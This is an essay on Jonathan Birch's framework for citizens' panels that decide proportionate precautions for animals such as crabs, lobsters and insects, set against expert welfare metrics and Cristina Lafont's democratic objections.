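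Broader options avoid this problem but give the government less guidance. Ninety-nine per cent of the assembly supported "forests and better forest management". Every party had supported planting trees at the 2019 election, but the Conservatives promised 30 million a year and Labour 100 million, and the assembly's vote did not favour either figure. A panel that meets for a few days can examine only a few detailed proposals, so somebody has to narrow the list beforehand.

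Birch takes his remedy from Hélène Landemore, who argues that assemblies must be open to views from outside. Organisers should publish the proposals well in advance, and stakeholders should be able to force the panel to consider further feasible options. A fishing association or an animal charity could then add a proposal that officials disliked.

This would catch many omissions, but somebody still has to decide what is feasible. Birch complains that an expert report on genome editing treated intensive farming as "entrenched", and he thinks the public is better placed to judge what is entrenched. If officials and their advisers can reject options as infeasible, they can keep an option off the list by making the same assumption. A stricter version would exclude only options that are physically or legally impossible and let the panel judge whether the others are realistic. That would make the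 list longer, and the panel would need more than six days.

### The four tests

Birch presents the PARC tests as useful questions in a useful order, not as a definition of "proportionate". An option that fails any test drops out, and one that passes all four counts as proportionate. Each test has a factual part for the experts and an evaluative part for the citizens.

| Test | What experts answer | What citizens answer |
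|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which rights would the measure restrict, and what other harms and costs would it probably cause? | If the measure is lawful, does it still depart too far from our shared values to deserve further discussion? |
| Adequacy | How much would each option reduce the risk? | How much remaining risk is acceptable? |
| Reasonable necessity | What would each adequate option cost, whom would it harm, and how could the government limit this? | Can we justify those costs to the people who would bear them? |
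| Consistency | How do people manage comparable risks, and would the measure create new ones? | Where the measure clashes with past practice, which of the two should change? |

Birch wants experts to give citizens' panels their answers in standardized language. They would attach a level of confidence to their claims, from "very low" to "very high", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They would also use a probability yardstick to fix the meaning of words such as "likely", as British intelligence analysts do. The analysts' yardstick would need changes, because it reserves "realistic possibility" for outcomes with a probability of at least 40 per cent. An animal can be a sentience candidate with a much lower probability of sentience than that, so an official who knew the yardstick could badly misread "realistic possibility" when it was applied to such an animal.

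Experts would avoid giving their private opinions on the questions left to the citizens, and organisers would encourage panel members not to defer to the experts. Birch describes this division of labour as approximate, since even choosing between "likely" and "highly likely" can involve a value judgement. A member who dislikes the expert's choice of word can ask the expert to defend it.

### An illustration: killing crabs and lobsters

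Suppose a panel has to choose between three policies for crabs and lobsters killed for food: no change to the law, mandatory electrical stunning before killing, or a ban on selling them for food. The evidence below is real, but the panel is imaginary and its verdicts are only guesses.

**Permissibility in principle.** Lawyers would first remove any option that violated an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture or slavery. None of the three does. A sales ban would restrict how people earn a living, but governments may lawfully restrict many rights for a good enough reason, so the panel could still consider it. Members could also reject a lawful option on moral grounds. Birch imagines a panel refusing to consider compulsory vaccination in a pandemic because it finds the idea deeply unethical. Some members might feel the same about leaving cooks free to boil animals alive, but a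 panel that wanted to compare all three options would probably keep "no change" for the next day.

An **adequate** measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible option can do that, reduces it the most. The scientists would have a good deal to report here. Fregin and Bickmeyer recorded the nervous systems of crustaceans in boiling water and found intense activity that began on immersion and lasted well over a minute, sometimes as long as two and a half. Roth and Øines reached a similar figure by heating crabs gradually, noting the internal temperature at which the animals stopped responding, and working out how long a crab in boiling water would take to get that hot.

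The evidence on stunning is less reassuring. A leading commercial stunner gave lobsters and crayfish something like an epileptic seizure, after which they did not respond to touch for ten minutes to an hour. When the experimenters dropped stunned crayfish into boiling water, the nervous response was much weaker but did not disappear. A stunned animal may be unconscious, or it may be paralysed and still feel something. An expert might therefore report high confidence that stunning weakens the response to boiling, but low confidence that it stops the animal from feeling anything.

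"No change" would probably fail this test. Existing rules already forbid avoidable pain when people kill animals, but Birch thinks their application to crabs is so ambiguous that a prosecution for boiling one is unlikely. The citizens would have to decide whether the risk that remains with stunning is acceptable. If they think it is, both stunning and a sales ban are adequate, and the panel can compare their costs the next day. If they think it isn't, only the ban is adequate, and the test of reasonable necessity would do little to restrain them because there would be no cheaper adequate option. The panel would in effect have made its hardest trade-off on the second day, before the experts had compared the costs in detail. Birch asks members to remember at this stage that people's shared way of life involves tolerating some risks, so they can take into account what a ban would destroy. But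 it would help if the organiser gave them the main cost figures by then.

Żuradzki, a philosopher at Jagiellonian University, argues that the framework should distinguish more clearly between kinds of risk aversion, since they lead to different policies. One member of the crab panel might care most about the worst case, in which a paralysed lobster feels everything, while another might discount that case because it seems improbable. They could then vote differently even if they agreed on all the evidence. Choosing between these attitudes is a value judgement, so on Birch's view it belongs to the citizens, but somebody has to explain the choice to them before they can make it deliberately.

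**Reasonable necessity.** A measure should not impose burdens beyond those reasonably necessary for it to be adequate, which rules out adding restrictions to a package that is already adequate. In 2018, for example, the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies rather than all synthetic pesticides.

Mandatory stunning would change little for many large companies. According to the Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), all the major British processors already use electrical equipment to stun or kill crustaceans, and none of the main supermarkets has sold them live for many years. A report covered by World Fishing found that 63 per cent of 30 seafood companies had published commitments to adopt or expand stunning. The cost would fall mainly on fishmongers, restaurants and caterers. A sales ban would affect all of these businesses,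 as well as every crew that catches crabs. If stunning is adequate, the ban fails because it goes further than necessary.

Birch argues that people without specialist knowledge are better placed than experts to judge whether a burden is justified to those who bear it, since most of those people have no specialist knowledge either. A burden on fishmongers, for example, has to be justified in terms they can follow without training in neuroscience.

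The verdict would also change if a cheaper method such as chilling were humane, because it would then be excessive to make every restaurant buy a stunner. FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) lists cooling among the humane alternatives to boiling, but the Shellfish Association of Great Britain expected official guidance to rule out chilling, freezing and ice baths for conscious animals. Birch reports that decapods take more than an hour to die in a home freezer and that crabs shed limbs in the process, though very rapid freezing might be acceptable. The experts would have to tell the citizens how good the evidence for each method is, since the citizens should not have to settle this dispute themselves.

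**Consistency.** The panel would next compare its preferred measure with how people treat other animals and other risks. In England, a person needs a certificate of competence to kill animals in a slaughterhouse, which takes three months of training. But anyone can order a live lobster online and kill it at home with no training. Mandatory stunning would narrow this gap. A sales ban would create another inconsistency, since shops could still sell pigs and chickens, whose sentience is better established. Members who supported the ban would have to explain why crabs deserve more protection than pigs, or accept that their reasoning applies to meat in general.

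Panel members considering stunning might reasonably ask why size should matter, since the Shellfish Association of Great Britain believed that the government's guidance would cover only the larger crustaceans and leave out prawns and shrimps. They could also compare stunning with laboratory experiments on decapods, where ministers are taking what the Home Office's *Regulation of decapods* (2026) calls a "phased approach" to introducing rules.

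The European Union treats consistency as agreement with past policy, but Birch rejects this because it would preserve old mistakes. He would let a panel depart from precedent if it can explain why. He also wants the panel to consider future risks, including those a precaution can create. If restaurants had to stun lobsters, some might buy cooked ones from countries with no such rule. Where both acting and not acting are dangerous, the panel should look for a response proportionate to both dangers, and decide which danger matters more only if it cannot find such a response.

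On these guesses, only mandatory stunning passes all four tests. But it is also the middle option of three, which should make anyone worried about expertise laundering suspicious. The list omits Birch's own recommendation. He thinks the uncertainty about stunning makes it proportionate to require a second precaution, quick mechanical killing after stunning and before boiling. He also suggests a one-day training course for cooks. If the list had included this package, members might well have judged stunning alone inadequate. A charity could have added the package during the consultation, but Birch describes no step at which members can add an option. He should probably include one, since they may see what is missing only after hearing the evidence on the second day.

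### Advice that politicians can refuse

A panel that voted for stunning would only be advising elected representatives. Birch leaves lawmaking to them because voters can remove a member of parliament who ignores their concerns, but cannot remove a panel member chosen by lot. He adds that politicians usually have good reason to follow a panel on such questions. Election campaigns are mostly about taxes and public services, so voters rarely examine candidates' views on lobster welfare.

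Birch makes an exception for recommendations that conflict with a core policy the government was elected on. For example, a panel might call for a moratorium on AI when the government has a mandate to invest in it. Such a conflict may be too deep for a panel to resolve, and he would then hold a referendum as a last resort. He doesn't want referendums as the normal method, because evidence about sentience keeps changing and a country cannot hold an informed national debate each time. These limits are partly a response to the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who objects that panels require everyone else to defer to reasons they have not heard.

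The exception could become very wide, because a government elected on a promise to support farmers and fishing communities could describe almost any costly precaution as a breach of that promise. Birch doesn't say who decides which commitments are core. If ministers decide, they can avoid both the recommendation and the referendum.

Panels would also deal only with fairly general rules. Birch proposes that companies should need a licence to farm insects and other sentience candidates or investigation priorities that have no welfare regulations. If no code of practice existed, the company would pay independent experts to write one, which would probably cost tens of thousands. Critics may say this would drive businesses abroad. A citizens' panel could help decide whether to set up the scheme and how strict to make it, but Birch would not convene one for each licence.

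Smaller organisations could borrow parts of the method. A university could hold its own panel. In Britain, the boards that review animal experiments already have lay members, but some have told Birch they feel marginalised by the experts and unsure of their role. The PARC tests would give these members questions they can answer as well as anyone. A chef with no time to hold a panel could at least ask whether he could justify his kitchen's rules to one. Birch calls this a poor substitute, because an imagined conversation does not protect anybody from the values of the person imagining it.

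Birch offers his recommendation to ban octopus farms as a proposal for a panel to judge. Following Philip Kitcher, he thinks a philosopher's role is to draw attention to neglected risks and suggest measures that a panel might find proportionate. He says a philosopher should not act as a sage who tells the public how to resolve its conflicts of value. Any citizen may make such proposals, and the philosopher's only advantage is some skill at making them precise.

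This somewhat understates Birch's influence. He led the review the government relied on, and a British panel on crabs would probably hear his evidence on its first day. His proposals would have an authority that a fishmonger's would not. The 2021 report also combined grades of evidence with recommendations on declawing and live sales, so ministers received his team's value judgements along with its science. Those recommendations were at least explicit, and a panel could have debated them.

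As a proposer, Birch must also accept a panel's decision when it goes against him. The philosopher Peter Carruthers once wrote that invertebrates have no direct moral claims on us, called the contrary belief "a serious moral perversion", and suspected that most ordinary people would agree with him. Birch expects that any informed panel worldwide would recognise some limits on what people may do to animals. But if a panel decided after proper deliberation that people may torture octopuses without limit, he says he would have to accept its verdict for public policy, though not for his private life.

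## The case for letting experts set the precautions

Suppose one citizens' panel decides how cooks must kill crabs, and two years later another decides how farmers must kill insects. Under the consistency test, the second panel would learn what the first had decided, but it might not learn how much weight the first had given to a crab's pain, because Birch's procedure doesn't require panels to state this. A standing body of experts could apply one measure of welfare to every animal, publish the figures behind each decision and revise them as new evidence emerged.

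In 2017, Birch himself wanted a fixed standard of evidence because experts' priorities had affected how they interpreted the research on decapods. People's priorities differ at least as much when they judge precautions, so an explicit standard might be useful there too.

### A common unit

One candidate is the wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, which some of Birch's colleagues at the London School of Economics defend as a common measure for public policy. It resembles the quality-adjusted life-year that health services use to compare treatments. One WELLBY is usually one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A policy that raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by half a point for two years would produce 1,000 WELLBYs. If officials are unsure whether a policy will work, they multiply the gain by the probability that it will to get the expected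 number of WELLBYs. Under this approach, the proportionate precautions for animals would be those that produce the most expected WELLBYs, after subtracting the losses to cooks and fishermen.

Two commentators on Birch's 2017 principle wanted something similar. The economist Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, saw no conflict between precaution and maximising expected welfare, and argued that people should be more cautious where the benefits of caution are large compared with its costs. The biologist Culum Brown proposed a risk assessment that gives the likely impact more weight the more animals are involved.

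A lobster cannot rate its life from 0 to 10, so a measure that covered lobsters would have to rely on pleasure and pain, which researchers would infer from behaviour and nerves. It would also need an exchange rate between a lobster's pain and a person's. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a paper on how to value populations, describes one way to set such a rate, which is to weight each animal by brain size, neuron count or lifespan, so that a typical fish might count as a tenth of an individual. Another option is to give every sentient being equal weight, so that the best possible ant life matters as much as the best possible elephant life. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review of Birch's book and two others, reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks this view has a realistic chance of being right.

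The choice of rule for weighing animals' pain against people's can determine which precautions are justified. Suppose a restaurant boils 10,000 lobsters a year and each suffers for two minutes. If a lobster's pain counts as much as a person's, the restaurant causes about 333 hours of agony a year, which would justify very expensive precautions. But a lobster has only about 100,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 85 billion. Weighted by neurons, the lobsters' suffering equals less than a second and a half of one person's agony, which would justify hardly any precautions. Discounting for doubt about whether lobsters are sentient would shrink both figures in the same proportion.

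### Multiplying by the number of insects

For insects, even a tiny weight may not keep the total down. The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

number of animals × probability of sentience × intensity of experience compared with a human's

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹, or ten billion billion. They suppose that insects have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and, if they are, one-millionth of a human's sentience. Multiplying these gives 10¹², so the world's insects would count for as much as a trillion humans, compared with the roughly eight billion humans alive. The table shows the results for other guesses.

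| Probability of sentience | Intensity compared with a human | Weight of all insects, in humans | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One-millionth | 1 trillion | 125 times as much |
| 1% | One-millionth | 100 billion | 12.5 times as much |
| 10% | One hundred-millionth | 10 billion | 1.25 times as much |
| 1% | One-billionth | 100 million | One-eightieth as much |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, so an expert would mislead people by publishing the first row with confidence. Publishing the whole table would at least show them that a low probability of sentience doesn't by itself make insects unimportant.

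The total for all insects is also of little use for judging a particular precaution. For that, experts need to know how many insects the measure would affect and how much better off it would leave them. Insect farms kill over a trillion insects a year, according to a figure cited in *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch, 2026). If each insect lives for a month, the assumptions in the first row make a year of insect farming equivalent to about 8,000 years of human experience. That is serious, roughly on the scale of a policy affecting everyone in a small town for a year, but it doesn't outweigh every human concern.

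Even experts who decided that wild insects mattered enormously might not know whether to aim for more of them or fewer. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* says that reducing populations of animals with fast life histories, which typically breed early and die young, would probably reduce suffering. But it also says there is reason to suspect that these animals have enough rewarding experiences to raise total welfare.

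### Sacrificing humans

In a review first circulated in September 2025, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Birch's principles, taken at face value, might require people to put their own interests far below those of insects or AI systems. They also argue that Birch avoids this conclusion without explaining why it is wrong.

One of their examples is a runaway trolley that will either destroy an ant colony of ten million or kill your neighbour. On the figures in the table's first row, the two sides are equal. Birch's advice to err on the side of caution doesn't help, because each choice guards against a different mistake. His claim that it is usually worse to wrongly deny sentience than to wrongly attribute it doesn't settle the matter either, because even if all insects are sentient, it doesn't follow that harming a million of them is worse than harming one human.

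The reviewers also ask why it would be disproportionate to raze London to save the vast numbers of insects and other animals that die there every year. They are sure that an ordinary citizens' panel would refuse, but they object that Birch's principles don't explain why the panel would be right, because his standards of proportionality are "undertheorized and left to committee". They suggest that if each species had seats in proportion to its numbers and its likely degree of sentience, a panel would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every representative of humans.

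One could answer that human interests weigh more because humans have more sophisticated minds. The reviewers reply that future AI systems might have minds more sophisticated than ours, and by the same reasoning people might have to make major sacrifices to spare those systems modest harms. They find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that humans are just above the highest threshold that matters. To remove human bias, they imagine an alien visitor who knows our science and our range of ethical views and applies Birch's precautions to every being on Earth. They doubt the alien would put humans first.

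One reviewer is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would sooner reject or qualify any principle that implies this. Two experts can therefore agree on an argument and still recommend opposite policies, which is a problem for the view that expertise will settle such questions.

Their practical objections to panels are weaker. They doubt that 150 people could hold a proper conversation, but Birch's members would deliberate at tables of 10 to 25. They say that citizens would have to study for a long time to understand disputes about consciousness, but his panels don't rule on whether an animal is sentient. A stronger objection is that it would be a great burden to convene a separate panel for every policy and every kind of animal, and to reconvene it whenever significant evidence appeared. A permanent expert body would avoid most of that burden.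 Even so, they find letting scientists decide without public input as unappealing as the other obvious alternatives.

### Which risks, and whose attitudes

Even if experts agreed on every number in the calculation, they would still need an attitude to risk. Someone who maximises expected value will give up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. She won't give up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, because the expected loss is only 5. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a distinctively precautionary person sometimes would, and they can't tell whether Birch wants caution in this stricter sense.

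Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. One is certain to prevent 5 units of suffering among chickens. The other will prevent 100 units among farmed insects if insects are sentient and will do nothing if they are not, and the probability that they are sentient is 10 per cent. The insect measure has an expected benefit of 10 units, so someone who maximises expected value chooses it. So does someone who most fears the worst case, in which insects are suffering and nobody helps them. But someone who most wants to avoid wasting public money chooses the chicken measure, because the insect measure has a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing.

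In *The varieties of precaution: Which risks, Whose attitudes?* (2026), Żuradzki wants such attitudes kept apart and asks Birch to explain more fully why the framework recommends different things in different cases. Birch gives priority to avoiding the mistake of treating a sentient being as though it felt nothing, and Żuradzki wants a justification for this that is more sensitive to the subject. Żuradzki (2021) made a related point about human brain surrogates created for research, arguing that regulators should consider the consequences of attributing too much moral status to them as well as too little.

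The mistakes do far more harm in some settings than in others. If doctors give pain relief to an unresponsive patient who turns out to feel nothing, they have usually lost little. If governments gave up insecticide-treated malaria nets to protect mosquitoes that turned out to feel nothing, children would have died for no benefit. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them under five. Yet Birch reports that one new treatment for nets cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they starve because they can't fly, which would be a terrible death for a sentient animal. A general preference for caution doesn't settle how to weigh these two harms. An expert could weigh them by expected value, but would then be choosing that method over the alternatives on everyone's behalf.

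### Birch's reply

Birch has two main objections to a common currency. The first is that its designers have to decide what counts as wellbeing. If they count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, they impose a utilitarian view that many people reasonably reject. A fisherman may value his independence for more than the pleasure it gives him, and a measure of pleasure would leave out that additional value. Birch thinks imposing such a measure would be justifiable only if there were genuine experts on how to weigh values and all of them were utilitarians of this kind. Otherwise, in his view, it would entrench the tyranny of expert values.

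The insect calculation also relies on the value judgement that many tiny harms add up to a large one. Someone who believes in strong individual rights would object to using totals in this way. As Birch observes, no defender of animal rights would let a farmer shoot a herd of elephants for trampling a field, and even if there were many more elephants, each would still pose only a small threat to the food supply. Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, rejects rights this strong for individual insects, but other philosophers defend them, and measurement can't settle that dispute.

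Birch's second objection is that there are many possible rules for comparing welfare across species and insufficient reason to prefer any of them. He asks whether a dog's WELLBY is worth the same as a human's, or seven times as much. Some animals may experience time faster than others, which intuitively should matter, but nobody knows how to include this in the comparison or has the evidence to do so.

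This is slightly too strong, because some rules are worse than others. Counting all neurons would give most of a person's weight to the cerebellum, although people born without one are still conscious. Precise figures are also sometimes unnecessary. Birch's book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whom doctors wrongly presumed unconscious and kept intubated for months without sedation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that rough ranges for the probability and severity of her suffering would have been enough to recommend sedation. But for lobsters, the two rules compared earlier differ by a factor of about 850,000, and discarding the worst rules still leaves a very wide range.

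But a citizens' panel has to compare species too. Suppose a panel requires restaurants to stun crabs at a cost of 10p each, but rejects a second precaution that would add £1. It has then decided that the remaining risk to a crab isn't worth £1 to remove. Its members may have relied on different intuitions, but their vote still implies limits on how much a crab's suffering can count. If no rule for comparing species is better supported than the others, that includes the panel's unstated rule.

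Birch can reply that a panel's rule doesn't need better support, because its authority comes from representing the public's values. That is a good answer to the question of who should decide, but it doesn't justify leaving the panel's weighing unstated. Birch demanded more openness in another debate, where commentators suggested that people should concentrate on reducing harm to insects instead of justifying it. He replied that anyone who promises to reduce harm "as far as possible" assumes that some reasons outweigh the duty to reduce it, and should try to say what they are. A panel that calls a precaution proportionate makes the same kind of assumption.

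A panel could meet this demand without letting a formula decide. Birch already lets experts present cost-benefit analyses when members discuss adequacy and reasonable necessity, as long as the results don't dictate the outcome. The experts could also work out how much a crab's suffering would have to count for each option to be worth its cost. Members would then see how much weight their votes implied for that suffering, and a later panel on insect farms could check whether it was being consistent.

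### What experts would need from the public

Before an expert body could set precautions itself, the public would need to decide whether anything besides pleasure and pain counts, such as liberty or an established way of life, and whether small harms to many animals can outweigh a large harm to one person. The public would also need to settle on an attitude to risk and an acceptable range of weights for different species. A government could put these questions to a citizens' panel every few years and let experts apply the answers to crab kitchens, octopus farms and insect farms. This would probably be more consistent than convening a new panel for each problem, and certainly cheaper.

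But people often can't tell what an abstract weight implies. A panel member might think one-millionth of a human was a modest weight for an insect, then withdraw it after learning that it could make insects collectively count for 125 times as much as humanity. Members would need to see what their answers meant for real kitchens and farms and revise them if the results seemed wrong, so they would still have to judge at least some precautions directly. The experts would also need legal authority to impose the results, which a measure of welfare can't give them.

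## The case for leaving the decision to voters and parliaments

In a democracy, the legal authority to tell cooks and farmers what to do comes from elections. Some defenders of electoral democracy argue that neither a citizens' panel nor a committee of experts has this authority, because in both cases a few people decide and everyone else has to comply. Birch partly agrees. He leaves lawmaking to parliament, but thinks politicians usually have good reason to do what a panel recommends. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) makes the fullest argument against that kind of deference.

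### Why a panel may not speak for the people outside it

Lafont starts from the idea that citizens who force rules on one another owe one another reasons. On this view, a law must be more than correct to be legitimate: the people who must obey it must also be able to come to accept it as reasonable. If a wise committee banned the boiling of crabs without persuading anybody, the ban might be right, but cooks would obey it only because they were ordered to.

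Members of a citizens' panel start out with roughly the same opinions as the rest of the country, which seems to avoid this problem, but many of them change their minds as they deliberate, as they are meant to, and their opinions then no longer match the country's. Lafont concludes that supporters of panels can't claim both that a panel's opinion is better than public opinion and that it is public opinion. She cites a case from Leicester in which a citizens' jury recommended one plan for the local hospitals while 150,000 people signed a petition demanding another. The petitioners had selected themselves, so they weren't a fair sample either. But voters had not elected the jurors and could not remove them, and it is hard to say why the jurors' judgement should have counted for more.

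Lafont objects to letting panels decide even if they could show perfectly what the public would think if it had time to study the question. Suppose 90 members of a panel of 150 vote to make restaurants stun lobsters and 60 vote against. A fishmonger who wasn't there can infer that most informed people would support the rule, but not that he would, because the 60 opponents heard the same evidence and discussed it for just as long. If the government expects him to accept the result anyway, it is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference.

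Birch restates this as "uncomprehending deference", in which people have to follow a decision without understanding or accepting the reasons for it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect that the decision will match the one they would have made themselves. Someone who knows nothing about crustaceans can vote as an animal charity recommends without deferring blindly, because she picked the charity for its values, but she didn't pick the panel. A clear published report would go a long way towards curing her ignorance, and if she reads it and finds it convincing, she is making up her own mind. Lafont welcomes that, but it means the voter still has to do the work of judging the question herself.

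The argument works less well when a panel is nearly unanimous. If 140 of the 150 had voted for stunning, an outsider with no unusual views would have good reason to expect that he would have voted the same way. Lafont accepts a similar point about majority rule, that a citizen who defers to majorities because this will most often get him his way isn't deferring blindly. MacKenzie and Warren accordingly suggest that people trust a panel more the closer it comes to consensus. Lafont replies that a near-unanimous vote may only express a prejudice that most people share. This is a different objection, since a shared prejudice would still match the outsider's values, but it may be the more important one for animals. For example, a near-unanimous vote to let farmers fatten pigs for bacon might mainly reflect how many of the panel's members eat bacon.

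Lafont also makes the practical argument that a government can leave citizens out of a decision but often needs them to carry it out. She points to racial segregation in American schools, which decades of legislation failed to end. A rule about killing lobsters at home would face the same difficulty, because no inspector visits home kitchens. The argument is weaker for large farms and processors, which officials can inspect whatever the public thinks. Lafont similarly concedes that central banks set interest rates without anyone's cooperation. But she adds that governments pursued free trade for decades without addressing the concerns of the people it hurt, and eventually met a backlash.

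### A panel that votes for veganism

Birch illustrates the objection with a panel that endorses a law making veganism compulsory while the public and its representatives remain far from convinced. He credits the example to Lafont, whose book has a slightly different version. She imagines a vegan minority ruling everyone else, and says this would not end industrial farming any sooner, because the vegans would still have to persuade people.

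In Birch's version, the government can either impose the law on people who reject it, which is undemocratic, or put it to a referendum or a vote in parliament. In a referendum, people would vote on the opinions they already held, and members of parliament would listen to those people and ignore the panel. The law would fail, and the panel would have achieved nothing. Birch adds that the voters would be doing nothing wrong. The panel may have split almost evenly, and it would be strange to tell everyone who agrees with its losing side to vote against their own convictions.

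Putting a citizens' assembly's recommendation to a public vote isn't always hopeless. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and almost 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year. The government had required 60 per cent, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39 per cent voted for it. But a voting system affects most people's daily lives much less than what they eat does.

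Lafont herself thinks panels can change minds. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) proposes that minorities use panels' conclusions as evidence. Campaigners often say that people would agree with them if they knew the facts, and they could argue this much more strongly if a random sample had learned the facts and agreed. Lafont would even accept panels that screen citizens' proposals before they go to parliament. She objects only when a panel's decision replaces debate among everyone else.

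Birch's panels only advise, so he and Lafont disagree less than the phrase "blind deference" suggests. They still differ over what a minister should do when a panel recommends a rule that most of the public doesn't yet support. Birch thinks the minister usually has good reason to go ahead with the rule, while Lafont sees the recommendation as a reason to start persuading people.

Persuading a society to recognise new rights can take centuries. In 1792 Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights. Taylor argued that if women had rights, animals would have them too, and he expected his readers to find this absurd. Lafont observes that it took 200 years of political struggle for many countries to recognise women's rights in law, while animal rights are only now seriously disputed. She thinks a panel can show how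 far people might move from their present views, but can't replace the struggle that changes a society's assumptions. This seems right, since a panel in 1792 would probably have found the idea of animal rights absurd too.

But animals bear most of the harm from the delay. Lafont's test of legitimacy is whether the people who must obey a law can accept the reasons for it. Animals don't obey laws, so the test doesn't entitle them to a justification, however much a law harms them.

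### Taking questions out of party politics

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that ordinary politics deals with some questions so badly that parliament should hand them to another body. He imagines a country where lenient sentencing works well until an offender on community service commits a horrific crime. An opposition politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if they would be expensive and increase crime. Pettit would have parliament appoint a commission to oversee sentencing, representing both the relevant experts and the people as a whole. He calls this depoliticisation. Birch prefers "departisanization", because panel members still argue about values, but not on behalf of parties.

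Lafont replies that a country is safe from this sort of manipulation only when the public as a whole has made up its mind. Most Europeans have firmly decided against the death penalty, so she doubts that any politician could exploit a crime to bring it back. She also argues that a commission that left the public uninformed would only delay the argument and invite resentment. She is probably right about the death penalty, but most questions about sentencing are never settled this way, and European politicians still campaign for longer sentences. Precautions for animals are more like these unsettled questions, because almost everyone opposes cruelty but few people have a firm view about how many hens a farmer should keep per square metre.

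Pettit also wants to limit panels' power. People chosen by lot may resemble the voters, but they don't have to face an election. He warns that if they had general power to make law, they would have "the standing of a benevolent despot", as Lafont quotes him. He would confine such bodies to particular questions, like the one in British Columbia, and subject their policies to approval by elected representatives or a referendum. Lafont answers that the government might as well then ask the representatives or the voters directly. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she argues that preventing despotism isn't enough. A country could spread its decisions among many panels with changing members, so that nobody dominated anybody, and citizens would still feel that the laws weren't theirs.

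Hélène Landemore would give panels more power than Birch or Pettit would, and she defends them by their results. She argues that people who think alike tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem, so a varied group can do better than a group of cleverer but similar people. Lafont objects that if panels are justified by their results, there is no reason to admit only citizens. A British panel on hens might do better with a few Swiss farmers on it. Lafont adds that finding the right answer doesn't get anyone else to accept it. Landemore seems to give way on the largest questions. Birch notes that she says assemblies should not make the decisions on "momentous issues", and that their work needs some later authorisation, which may be a referendum.

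### Lobsters and chickens

Birch finds Lafont's objection powerful but thinks much of its force comes from its radical example, compulsory veganism. He would use panels only for questions that political parties neglect and on which people already share a starting point, in this case the duty to take proportionate precautions.

This restriction doesn't fully answer the argument about the fishmonger. He may well agree that people should take proportionate steps to protect lobsters, and so may all 150 panel members. But they split 90 to 60 over which steps are proportionate, and he still doesn't know which side he would have joined. The restriction does make blind deference less serious, because it keeps panels away from questions central to anyone's way of life. That may be good enough for lobster stunning, since elected governments already make many minor rules that few citizens examine, and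 voters can still punish a minister who follows a panel's bad advice.

The restriction is a bigger problem when applied to mainstream meat production. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Birch's book is mainly about harder cases, but chickens are on his list of sentience candidates and his principles apply to them. Most people eat meat, so they agree much less about what they should give up for chickens than about how a restaurant should treat a lobster. Parties don't neglect farming either. Governments have ministers for it, farmers' unions lobby them, and pig farming was an issue in Denmark's 2026 election. A panel would therefore have more authority over lobsters than over chickens, even though far more chickens are farmed and the evidence that they can suffer is stronger.

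Under this restriction, panels could still recommend some changes to chicken farming, such as slower-growing breeds or less crowded sheds. These changes would mainly make chicken more expensive, whereas a ban on eating it would change how most people live.

Panels seem to have the best claim where the public has hardly formed an opinion, as with insect farming, because there is no settled majority to override. Lafont also sees a use for panels on new or uncertain issues, because they can give citizens the main facts and arguments before anyone has to decide.

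### What voters have done for animals

One argument against letting voters decide is the suspicion that a meat-eating majority will neglect animals. Switzerland and many American states let campaigners put proposals directly to voters, so we can check this against actual votes. These votes show what majorities will support, though they don't fully test Lafont's view, since she isn't arguing for direct democracy and thinks votes based on uninformed opinion also fall short of her ideal. The table lists some of the best-known votes.

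| Date | Place | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1893 | Switzerland | Ban slaughter without prior stunning | 60% |
| December 1978 | Switzerland | Approve a national animal protection act | 82% |
| November 2008 | California | Give hens, pigs and calves room to turn around | 63% |
| March 2010 | Switzerland | Require every canton to have a lawyer for animals | Under 30% |
| November 2016 | Massachusetts | Ban extreme confinement, and sales of products from it | 78% |
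| November 2018 | California (Proposition 12) | Set minimum space for hens, pigs and calves, including for imports | 63% |
| February 2022 | Switzerland | Ban all experiments on animals and humans | 21% |
| September 2022 | Switzerland | End factory farming | 37% |
| November 2024 | Denver | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| November 2024 | Sonoma County, California | Phase out large livestock farms | 15% |

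Proposition 12 required farmers to keep hens out of cages and to give each breeding pig at least 24 square feet. It also banned shops from selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in worse conditions, including animals raised in other states. Pork producers sued, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld the law. The Swiss proposal of September 2022 went further. It would have given farmers 25 years to start treating all farm animals at least as well as the 2018 organic standards required, and it would have applied to imports too. The government and parliament opposed it, and almost exactly the same share of voters rejected it as had approved Proposition 12.

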